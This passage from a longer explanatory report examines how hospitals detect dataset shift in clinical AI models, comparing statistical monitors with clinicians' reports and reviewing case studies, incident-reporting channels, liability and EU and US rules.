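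A test on inputs compares recent patients with a reference set of earlier ones. This is simple for a single number such as temperature. For X-rays, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a neural network to reduce each image to 512 numbers. They then measured the difference between the two sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

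MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If nothing has changed, old images resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, so the difference is close to zero. To test whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the software shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one.

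A test on outputs can make the same comparison with the model's scores instead of the images. Another method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which keeps a running total. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tried this on two commercial chest X-ray programs. It estimated, from each patient's age and sex, how likely the program was to report a given finding. After each X-ray, it raised the total if the result was more likely under doubled odds than under the expected odds, and lowered it if the result was less likely. If the expected probability is 10%, a positive result adds ln(2/1.1), about 0.60, and a negative one subtracts ln(1.1), about 0.10. At the expected rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions. If the odds double, the total climbs until it crosses a limit.

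The study included a separate chart to detect a halving of the odds. Such a chart could reveal a drop in flags, which users tend to welcome or overlook.

Tracking accuracy means waiting for labels, calculating a measure such as sensitivity, and comparing it with its earlier value. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a test that raises an alarm only if

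M(before) − M(after) > τ

where M is the chosen measure and τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. With enough patients, even a trivial fall becomes statistically significant, and τ stops the monitor from raising an alarm over it. They also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which is close to the calculation above.

### Chest X-rays in Ontario

Kore and colleagues tested these approaches on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. Their model checked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's AUROC stayed roughly level, but a detector that combined the images with the model's outputs picked up the change after a delay.

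The detector had some built-in delay because it compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. Meanwhile, X-rays with the typical signs of COVID-19 had become common and patients with other illnesses were staying away. Kore and colleagues describe both changes as "obvious to human radiologists". They didn't test any radiologists, but it's hard to doubt them in this case.

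The steady AUROC may mean that the shift did little harm to the model's performance, or that averaging over 14 findings hid some of the harm. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while accuracy on individual findings changed more. Tracking each finding separately would be more sensitive, but they found the results very noisy.

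The detector's performance depended heavily on sample size. Another artificial test replaced some of the new images with images of men. With 500 images in each set, the detector missed the change at every proportion tested. With 4,000, it detected the change once 40% of the new set had been replaced. Collecting 4,000 X-rays might take a large radiology service days and a small one months.

Simply counting the men and women would have worked better here. If half of the patients were men initially, replacing 40% of the set with men raises their share to 70%. By the formula above, a count of each patient's recorded sex would need about 47 patients to detect this. The detector had to find the difference among hundreds of numbers, most of which have little to do with sex. But a count only helps if someone chooses the right variable and the hospital records it. Trillium did not collect patients'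 race or ethnicity, so Kore and colleagues couldn't test for a shift in either.

The detector was also much more sensitive to changes in some patient groups than in others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, which could leave older patients less protected.

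### Hospital records in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) monitored a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The study used past records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in and around Toronto. Its detector compared the model's outputs for different groups or periods, so it needed no labels.

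The detector found a shift when researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, and for patients who came from nursing homes. It found none when two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin in February 2015, the kind of change that Finlayson and colleagues warn about in their letter. Perhaps the model relied little on troponin, or perhaps the detector wasn't sensitive enough. A doctor who reported the new test would have been right that testing had changed, but her report might have led only to an unnecessary check.

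At another hospital, the detector found shifts after doctors began to order fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) and fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots). The BNP change lowered the model's AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer change lowered it by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases. The doctors presumably knew that they were ordering fewer tests, but they were very unlikely to guess that this would make predictions less accurate for patients with digestive diseases.

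Whether a monitor detects a shift can depend on the period it examines. The detector found no shift when Subasri and colleagues compared the whole pandemic with earlier years, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. A short window can catch a brief shift that a long one averages away, but it contains fewer patients and so misses smaller changes.

They also report that updating the model after each alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not updating it. This is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had a perfect AUROC of 1, the original would have scored only 0.56, and elsewhere they report 0.75 or more for the original in several groups of patients. Their results on detection don't depend on this figure.

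### Finding harmful shifts without labels

Most detectors respond to any difference in the data, harmful or not. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method designed to respond only to shifts that make a model less accurate.

The method first trains a model with a range of plausible settings for its last layer instead of a single set. Each draw from this range gives a slightly different version of the model. The versions mostly agree on patients like those in the training data. For unfamiliar patients, the training data constrain the predictions less, so the versions disagree more often and the model is more likely to be wrong.

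The software then takes a batch of past patients and finds the version that disagrees most often with the main model:

φ = largest value, over all versions, of (patients classified differently from the main model / patients in the batch)

The software repeats this for many batches of past patients to find the normal range of φ. Once the model is in use, the software calculates φ for each new batch and raises an alarm if the value is unusually high. For example, if φ is below 12% in 95 of 100 past batches, a new batch with a φ of 20% would trigger an alarm.

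Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two medical datasets in which models were known to become less accurate when moved to different hospitals. The table gives the average share of tests in which D3M raised an alarm.

| | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Lymph-node slides | 89% | 93% | 99% |

D3M's results for slides are impressive, since a test on the model's outputs raised an alarm in only 16% of runs with ten slides. Its results for heart disease varied so much between runs that it raised an alarm less often with 20 cases than with 10. With 50 cases, a simpler test raised an alarm in 98% of runs, more often than D3M.

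They also trained a model on hospital patients from before 2018 and ran it on later ones. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on groups with more and more older patients, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. A hospital would want a monitor to respond this way in both cases, though the other methods also detected the change in age.

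No method without labels can detect a pure concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes but P(X) stays the same. The inputs look the same as before, and the scores and the disagreements between model versions don't change either, because they depend only on the inputs. If a new treatment halved the death rate among patients with the same readings, D3M would not detect the change. But the doctors who gave the treatment could expect the scores to be too high.

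### What monitors miss

Accuracy monitoring can detect a concept shift, but only as quickly as labels arrive. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that reliable labels, such as those from clinicians' chart reviews or pathology results, are slow and costly to get. Partly to allow for such delays, Subasri and colleagues updated a model with the previous 60 days of data, which gave their best results.

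Software can produce substitute labels faster. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The paper warns that these labels may be wrong. If radiologists see the imaging model's output before writing their reports, they may also accept a wrong result and write a report that agrees with it, and the monitor then counts the error as a correct prediction.

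When clinicians agree with a model more over time, they may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking it. At one of the two hospital groups in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, four doctors accepted about 70% of the AI's results at the start, and the fitted trend rose to a little over 80% by the tenth session. At the other group, agreement stayed level. The study had no verified diagnoses, so either explanation could account for the rise.

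*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if radiologists stop reading some of the scans, hospitals lose the evidence from discrepancy audits, which compare readings of the same scan to find mistakes. In this respect, statistical monitoring depends on clinicians more than it competes with them, because they provide much of the ground truth it uses.

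A labeled sample can also stop matching the hospital's current patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of men and 30% of women, so the sample gives an error rate of 12%. If the hospital's patients become 10% men and 90% women but the sample stays the same, the monthly figure remains 12% while the real error rate is 28%. A doctor on the ward would notice that most of her patients were now women.

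Shift in a small group is hard to detect with any method. If a group accounts for 2% of alerts, a hospital needs 7,650 alerts to collect 153 from that group. At 50 alerts a day, this would take about five months, and a single clinician could not realistically see enough alerts.

Monitors raise false alarms too. A hospital that ran 20 independent charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over a given period, would have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chest X-ray study found apparent drift in four findings across the two programs, but it ran many charts without correcting for their number, so some of the four may be due to chance. It also lost the input and output data from one hospital group because the monitoring platform deleted raw data after 30 days. The researchers reported this loss even though some of them work for the company that makes the platform.

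### An alarm without a cause

The cause of a decline in performance may be unclear even when the decline itself is certain. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people to estimate their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores.

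By the formula above, detecting this drop takes about 690 high-scoring patients with known outcomes. The health service had more than half a million such patients each year. A doctor with 1,000 patients would have about 100.

Kolla and colleagues found that 19 of the model's inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits and the use of telehealth. But when they retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most or had the strongest effects, the decline was as large as before. Their own figures suggest why. Because the high-risk group is always a tenth of all patients,

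positive predictive value = sensitivity × share of patients admitted or dead within 90 days / 0.10

Sensitivity was about 48% in both years, but the share of patients who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That drop alone would lower positive predictive value from about 18% to about 14%. As in the sepsis example, the alerts became less accurate mainly because the outcome became rarer.

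The figures don't show why there were fewer. Veterans may have been healthier, or sick veterans may have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic. If they stayed away, high-scoring patients may have needed as much help as before, and recalibrating the model to predict lower risks could have made things worse. The veterans' doctors could have said whether their patients were avoiding hospital. Kore and colleagues say that there is no trustworthy automated way to find the cause of a shift, and that statisticians dispute the method researchers often use to explain one.

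### What clinicians add

Advance notice of a change makes an alarm much easier to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor detects 80% of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of other weeks. If a harmful shift begins in one week out of 100, only about 14% of the monitor's alarms are correct (0.008 / 0.0575). Now suppose a radiographer has reported a software upgrade, and 30% of such upgrades harm the model. An alarm from the same monitor in the week of the upgrade has an 87% chance of being correct (0.24 / 0.275). Such a report also gives the date of the change, which the Scottish breast-screening researchers had to find for themselves.

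Clinicians can also judge whether a change matters. In the chest X-ray study, one program began to report an unfolded aorta less often, and the other began to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. A CUSUM chart shows both changes as shifts in the odds. A radiologist would probably worry much less about the first, since an unfolded aorta is common in older people and often harmless, while each report of a mass may lead to a CT scan and frighten the patient.

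Clinicians can also review recent cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that assess the output of other clinical AI, recommends this in addition to rerunning stored cases, which can't show whether such a system is still reliable for the current mix of patients. The review gives clinicians a defined task with a known sample, and they don't have to notice a decline while doing something else.

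### How much harm occurs first

Dolin and colleagues write that by the time clinicians detect a decline in a model, "significant harm may have already occurred". Their position paper offers no measurements to support this, and the claim concerns occasional manual evaluations by clinicians, not complaints from a ward.

Statistical monitoring can detect a moderate decline in a model's performance sooner than an individual clinician can. Suppose sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% at a hospital where 20 clinicians see equal numbers of patients. A monitor that receives labels promptly needs 63 true cases to detect the drop, by which time the model has missed nine or ten more patients than it would have before the decline. By the time one clinician has seen 63 true cases, the hospital has had 1,260, and the model has missed about 190 extra patients. Even this assumes that the clinician learns about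 every missed case, which she won't.

In the same example, accuracy monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, though after fewer patients have been harmed. Tests on inputs can detect a shift sooner, and a warning about a planned change can come before it affects anyone. The claim also does not apply to every failure that clinicians notice. Staff would see within a day that a model had stopped producing scores, and nurses complained about Michigan's alerts without waiting for outcomes. Many hospitals may have no monitor to compare with their clinicians. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

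In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis and colleagues divide the work into four parts.

| Part | What people do | Who leads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Build models that are less sensitive to shift | Data scientists, with clinicians' advice | No model can withstand every shift |
| Preemptive | Look out for planned changes and adjust models beforehand | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff | Takes constant expert attention, and some changes are unforeseeable |
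| Responsive | Monitor data and accuracy, and update models that decline | Data scientists, with clinicians' advice | Some alarms have no clinical importance, and some repairs must wait for new data |
| Reactive | Report and investigate problems that users notice | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff | Patients may be at risk before anyone notices |

Davis and colleagues treat user reports as a last resort and include them only in the reactive part of their scheme. Clinicians also help lead the preemptive part, where they only have to report upcoming changes. The scheme is a proposal, and Davis and colleagues give no data on how well it works or what it costs. The preemptive part works only if the hospital keeps its list of models and their inputs up to date.

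The fall in D-dimer tests in Toronto is the sort of change the scheme could handle well. If the doctors had decided on it in advance, they could have told the team the date and the reason, and the team could have looked up every model that used the test. Data scientists could then have tracked each model's accuracy from that date, separately for different groups of patients. This tracking could have revealed the decline among patients with digestive diseases, which the doctors had no reason to expect.

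## What happens to a clinician's report, and who is responsible for acting on it?

A clinician's report can lead a hospital to pause a model, as the nurses' complaints did at Michigan. This happens only if someone reads the report, connects it to the model and has the authority to act on it. Usually only the hospital can do all of this. Nobody seems to have counted how many reports staff make about clinical models or how many lead to action, but surveys of other safety-reporting systems suggest that many problems go unreported.

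### From the ward to the committee

Suppose that after the change to new diagnosis codes, a nurse spots the wrong entry "Chronic kidney disease: no" among the inputs to a patient's sepsis score. The easiest response is to ignore the score and rely on her own judgment. This may protect her patient, but nobody learns that other patients' scores are wrong too.

A clinician will report the problem only if she suspects the software rather than a colleague's typing error. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of such reports, lists three reasons why hospital staff under-report problems with medical devices in general: they don't connect the harm with the device, they don't know how to report it, or they work in a culture where people don't report.

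In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues want a process that lets front-line staff flag a possible dataset shift and leads to a formal review by the AI governance committee. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, prefer to use the incident systems that hospitals already have. Their September 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, advises hospitals to treat unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and major drops in performance after an update like any other patient safety event.

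Staff already know how to use the incident system. But a form designed for falls and medication errors may be set up to record what happened to a patient. It would need to let the nurse report the wrong input she found, even though it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

There is better evidence on how many hospitals have committees to evaluate AI than on how many have channels for reporting problems with it. According to ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and about 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch. ONC gives no figure for hospitals where a nurse can report a problem with a model. Its survey went mainly to chief information officers, who may not know what happens on the wards, and only 51% of hospitals replied.

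Three-quarters of these hospitals held several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison holds only if each body has its own task. If they share one, each may assume that another is dealing with the nurse's report.

### Triage and investigation

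Someone then has to decide how urgent the report is and whether it resembles earlier ones. *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* describes group interviews with managers who handle incident reports. The managers said people often classify incidents inconsistently, and they wanted software that groups similar incidents. Half of the groups also wanted an immediate alarm for serious events. If one manager files the nurse's report under "documentation error" and another files a similar report under "software fault", neither will see that both describe the same broken mapping.

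The nurse can make this step easier by being specific. A data analyst can do little with "The score seems low," but if the nurse writes "The score lists no kidney disease for a patient who has it," the analyst can check the same day by counting how many patients with a kidney-disease code reach the model without it. The committee doesn't need a second report before ordering this check.

*From model failure to system harm* proposes that an AI incident report include the product and version, the inputs, the output, what the user did in response, how severe the event was, and whether it has happened before. The nurse can describe her response and the patient's condition, but she probably doesn't know the version number, which software could add automatically. Automatic records are not enough on their own because, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, they may lack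 information about the clinical setting and be hard to interpret, which makes errors difficult to reproduce.

If the check confirms the fault, the committee has to choose between pausing the model and leaving it on during the repair. Pausing is not always safer. Suppose the model used to catch 80 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and the missing code has reduced this to 70. If staff would catch only 60 without the model, they would miss more patients with it switched off. The committee could leave it on, warn the wards that scores for patients with kidney disease are too low, and restore the mapping. A pause would be easier to justify if the fault had caused a large number of false alerts.

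Finlayson and colleagues ask for feedback to the reporter, which may encourage further reporting. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* notes that various publications cite a lack of direct feedback as a reason for under-reporting. If the nurse hears nothing, she may conclude that reporting is a waste of time and not report the next fault.

### How often staff report problems

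Research on clinical AI contains little information about reporting. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies, only two of which planned in advance how to monitor adverse events. Both relied mainly on patient-reported side effects and did not actively look for harm from the AI. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

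Surveys of general incident reporting give some idea of what to expect, though most are from settings unlike a large American hospital. In *Relationship between patient safety culture and staff motivation in Tunisian operating rooms*, 86.9% of 236 staff had submitted no adverse event report in the previous year. In *Nurses’ knowledge and practice on patient safety in tertiary medical college hospitals*, the figure was 28.4% of 4,982 nurses in Bangladesh. These numbers don't show how many events each person witnessed, but it is unlikely that nearly nine in ten operating-room staff saw nothing worth reporting in a year.

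Staff seem to see the value of reporting. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined 15 studies of medical device reporting and found that about 94% of health professionals agreed that reporting improves patient safety. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a UK pilot survey, participants accepted that they should report suspected AI errors and bias, for example through the Yellow Card scheme of the country's medicines and devices regulator. But they wanted the process to be simple, because clinicians are under immense time pressure. Making reports quicker to file may therefore help more than persuading staff that reporting matters.

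A hospital can learn about a widespread fault even if few people report it. Suppose 40 nurses each see a wrong score caused by the missing kidney code, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The hospital has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of receiving at least one report, but only a 60% chance of receiving at least two. If each nurse has a 2% chance of reporting, these figures fall to 55% and 19%. A committee that waits for a second report before investigating will miss many faults that someone has already reported.

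### Pooling reports from several hospitals

Drug regulators pool reports because any one place produces only a small number. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* explains that patients, carers, health professionals and manufacturers can all report a suspected drug reaction, and experts then collect, check and combine the reports. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend something similar for AI. They advise hospitals to remove identifying details from reports and send them to an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects reports in confidence.

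Pooling reports in a national database works best when many hospitals have the same fault. If a vendor's update makes a sepsis model worse at hundreds of hospitals, one report from each would look like an isolated complaint until someone combined them. Pooling helps much less with a mapping error at a single hospital, because no other hospital will have seen it. Many dataset shifts are local in this way, so hospitals also need to search their own reports for patterns.

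Counts of reports can also mislead. Suppose one hospital sends 12 reports about a model that issued 6,000 alerts, and another sends 3 reports about a model that issued 500. The second hospital sent fewer reports but three times as many per alert (6 per 1,000 compared with 2). *From model failure to system harm* says that existing counts of events lack reliable denominators, like the alert totals here, and that often nobody can isolate the AI's contribution to an event.

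Even the number of reports per alert depends partly on how willing staff are to report. Across the eight hospitals in the Bangladeshi study, the share of nurses who had reported nothing in a year ranged from 19.8% to 39.1%. A hospital may therefore have more reports because its model is worse or because its staff are more willing to report.

### The dispute over vigilance

Most critics of relying on clinicians object to having them review each output before it affects a patient, which is more demanding than reporting problems. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warned in JAMA in 2024 against relying on clinicians' vigilance, but they still think better design can make it more effective, so their argument is for supporting clinicians, not removing them.

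Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the BMJ that having a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. If the endocrinologist in their thyroid example accepts the AI's output, she could order an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, she may also be liable for the delayed diagnosis.

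If doctors accept outputs they doubt because disagreeing takes more work, the hospital's records will show agreement even as the model gets worse, which could make dataset shift harder to detect. The remedy is to make overriding an output at least as easy as accepting it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in the Lancet, describing human oversight as mostly "symbolic reassurance". They consider constant oversight unrealistic in many poorer countries, where each doctor has very many patients. A single reviewer is also unlikely to detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. They want communities to share in governing these systems, with the authority to suspend harmful ones, and legal liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI.

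Others have raised the same worry about blame. Christopher Myers, a management professor quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), says that assistive AI risks placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) state the worry in their title, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, writes that the idea of final responsibility resting with the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice".

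*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that, in the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continued support. In the long term, he wants medical AI that can work without constant oversight by clinicians. Hospitals would then need another way to learn of a shift, because there might be no clinician in a position to notice it.

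According to Duke Health's *Comment*, a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine by Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. The nurse in the example would have to know that the model uses kidney disease, have time to compare its inputs with the patient's notes, be allowed to disregard the score, and have some way to act on her decision. A hospital can test each of these conditions on a ward, so they are more useful than a general instruction to be vigilant.

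The experiments on automation bias support these critics' doubts about checking individual outputs, but they are less relevant to whether a hospital should collect reports.

### Why a committee still needs reports

A reviewer who catches only 30% of a model's wrong outputs may be a good source of reports, despite being a poor safeguard because the other 70% can still affect patients. A problem such as a missing diagnosis code affects many patients, and the hospital needs only one report to correct it for all of them. The reviewer doesn't need the authority to switch off the model, as long as the report reaches someone who has it.

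The committee also needs information that isn't in its data. A monitor may show that alerts have doubled, but a nurse can say that staff have started to ignore them. At the 21% of AI-using hospitals that did not say they monitored their models after launch, complaints may be the main warning of a decline. (Most of these hospitals answered "don't know", so some of them may have had a monitor after all.)

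Hospitals can collect some of this information without asking anyone to fill in a form. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* suggests using clinicians' edits, ratings, and decisions to accept or override an output as evidence of how well a tool works. An analyst could notice that overrides have become more common on one ward, which no individual nurse could see. But an override without a reason doesn't show whether the model or the clinician was wrong, so these records would be much more useful if clinicians also chose a short reason from a list.

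If a hospital keeps clinicians' reports as part of the system, then after a patient is harmed it could blame the nurses for not reporting the fault sooner. It is fairer to ask clinicians only to report problems they notice, and to make the committee responsible for looking for the rest. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that a hospital's policies name who monitors each tool, and that a designated person handle AI safety events.

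### When nobody has made an obvious mistake

Dataset shift makes it especially hard to assign legal responsibility. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* identifies three parties who could be liable. Physicians may be responsible because they make the final decision and are expected to check the AI's output. A healthcare organisation may share liability if it uses untested tools, trains staff badly or provides too little oversight. Developers can be liable if the system is flawed.

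In the kidney-disease example, each party has a defence. The developer sold a model that worked with the old codes, the hospital had to adopt the new ones, and the doctor relied on a score that looked plausible. As a matter of fairness rather than law, the hospital's defence is probably the weakest, because it chose when to change the mapping and could have compared the model's inputs before and after. If the vendor controlled the mapping and didn't mention the change, its defence is much weaker.

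*The Compelling Need for Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight* (Ratwani, Classen and Longhurst, 2024) calls for developers and users to share responsibility for testing and certifying AI. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a JAMA Summit report that proposes involving developers, clinicians, regulators and patients throughout a tool's life. Sharing responsibility makes sense because none of these groups has all the information, but shared responsibility is easy to neglect unless a contract or policy states who must do what. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to decide who will monitor a tool at the time they buy it, and to set up a channel for vendors to announce updates and hospitals to report local problems.

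### What the rules require

Rules in Europe and the United States put most of the duty to monitor and report on organisations. The rules differ mainly in whether they are binding and which models they cover.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | FDA rules on device reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary, September 2025 | Binding, for regulated devices only |
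| Developer | Design the system so that people can understand, override and interrupt it | No direct duty, but hospitals should ask how it tested the tool | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
| Hospital | Assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its use | Monitor tools according to risk, and record and share safety events | Report deaths and serious injuries |
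| Individual clinician | Carry out any oversight the hospital assigns | No direct duty, but hospitals should provide training | May report voluntarily |

Under the EU AI Act, the organisation that uses an AI system, here usually the hospital, is its deployer. *Beyond Automation* explains that Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with van de Sande's four conditions but don't include time, unless it counts as support. The guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, adds that these people must have the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

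As adopted in 2024, Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a system in use. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health or safety, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A nurse's report could supply that reason, so a hospital without a working channel for such reports may unknowingly fail to meet this duty.

None of this applies yet. An amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to The National Law Review. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays will therefore usually have until August 2028 to comply, although existing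 medical device law still applies.

American hospitals have more detailed advice but fewer obligations. The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, as is the certification based on it that launched in 2026. According to 24x7, the certification does not certify individual AI products. Its standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Safety reporting had its own heading in the 2025 guidance but is not one of these areas, though the monitoring standards may include it. The Joint Commission and CHAI defend voluntary reporting because they say regulation could stifle innovation, but it leaves the hospitals with the weakest oversight free to report nothing.

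The FDA's rules are binding but don't cover many of the models that nurses and doctors use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that predictive risk scores in emergency departments are often developed locally and unregulated, while diagnostic AI in radiology is regulated as a medical device. Even for a regulated device, a hospital must report only a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. If a nurse notices, before anyone is hurt, that a locally built sepsis score has lost its kidney-disease input, the FDA's device rules don't require the hospital to tell anyone, and the hospital decides whether to repair the model.
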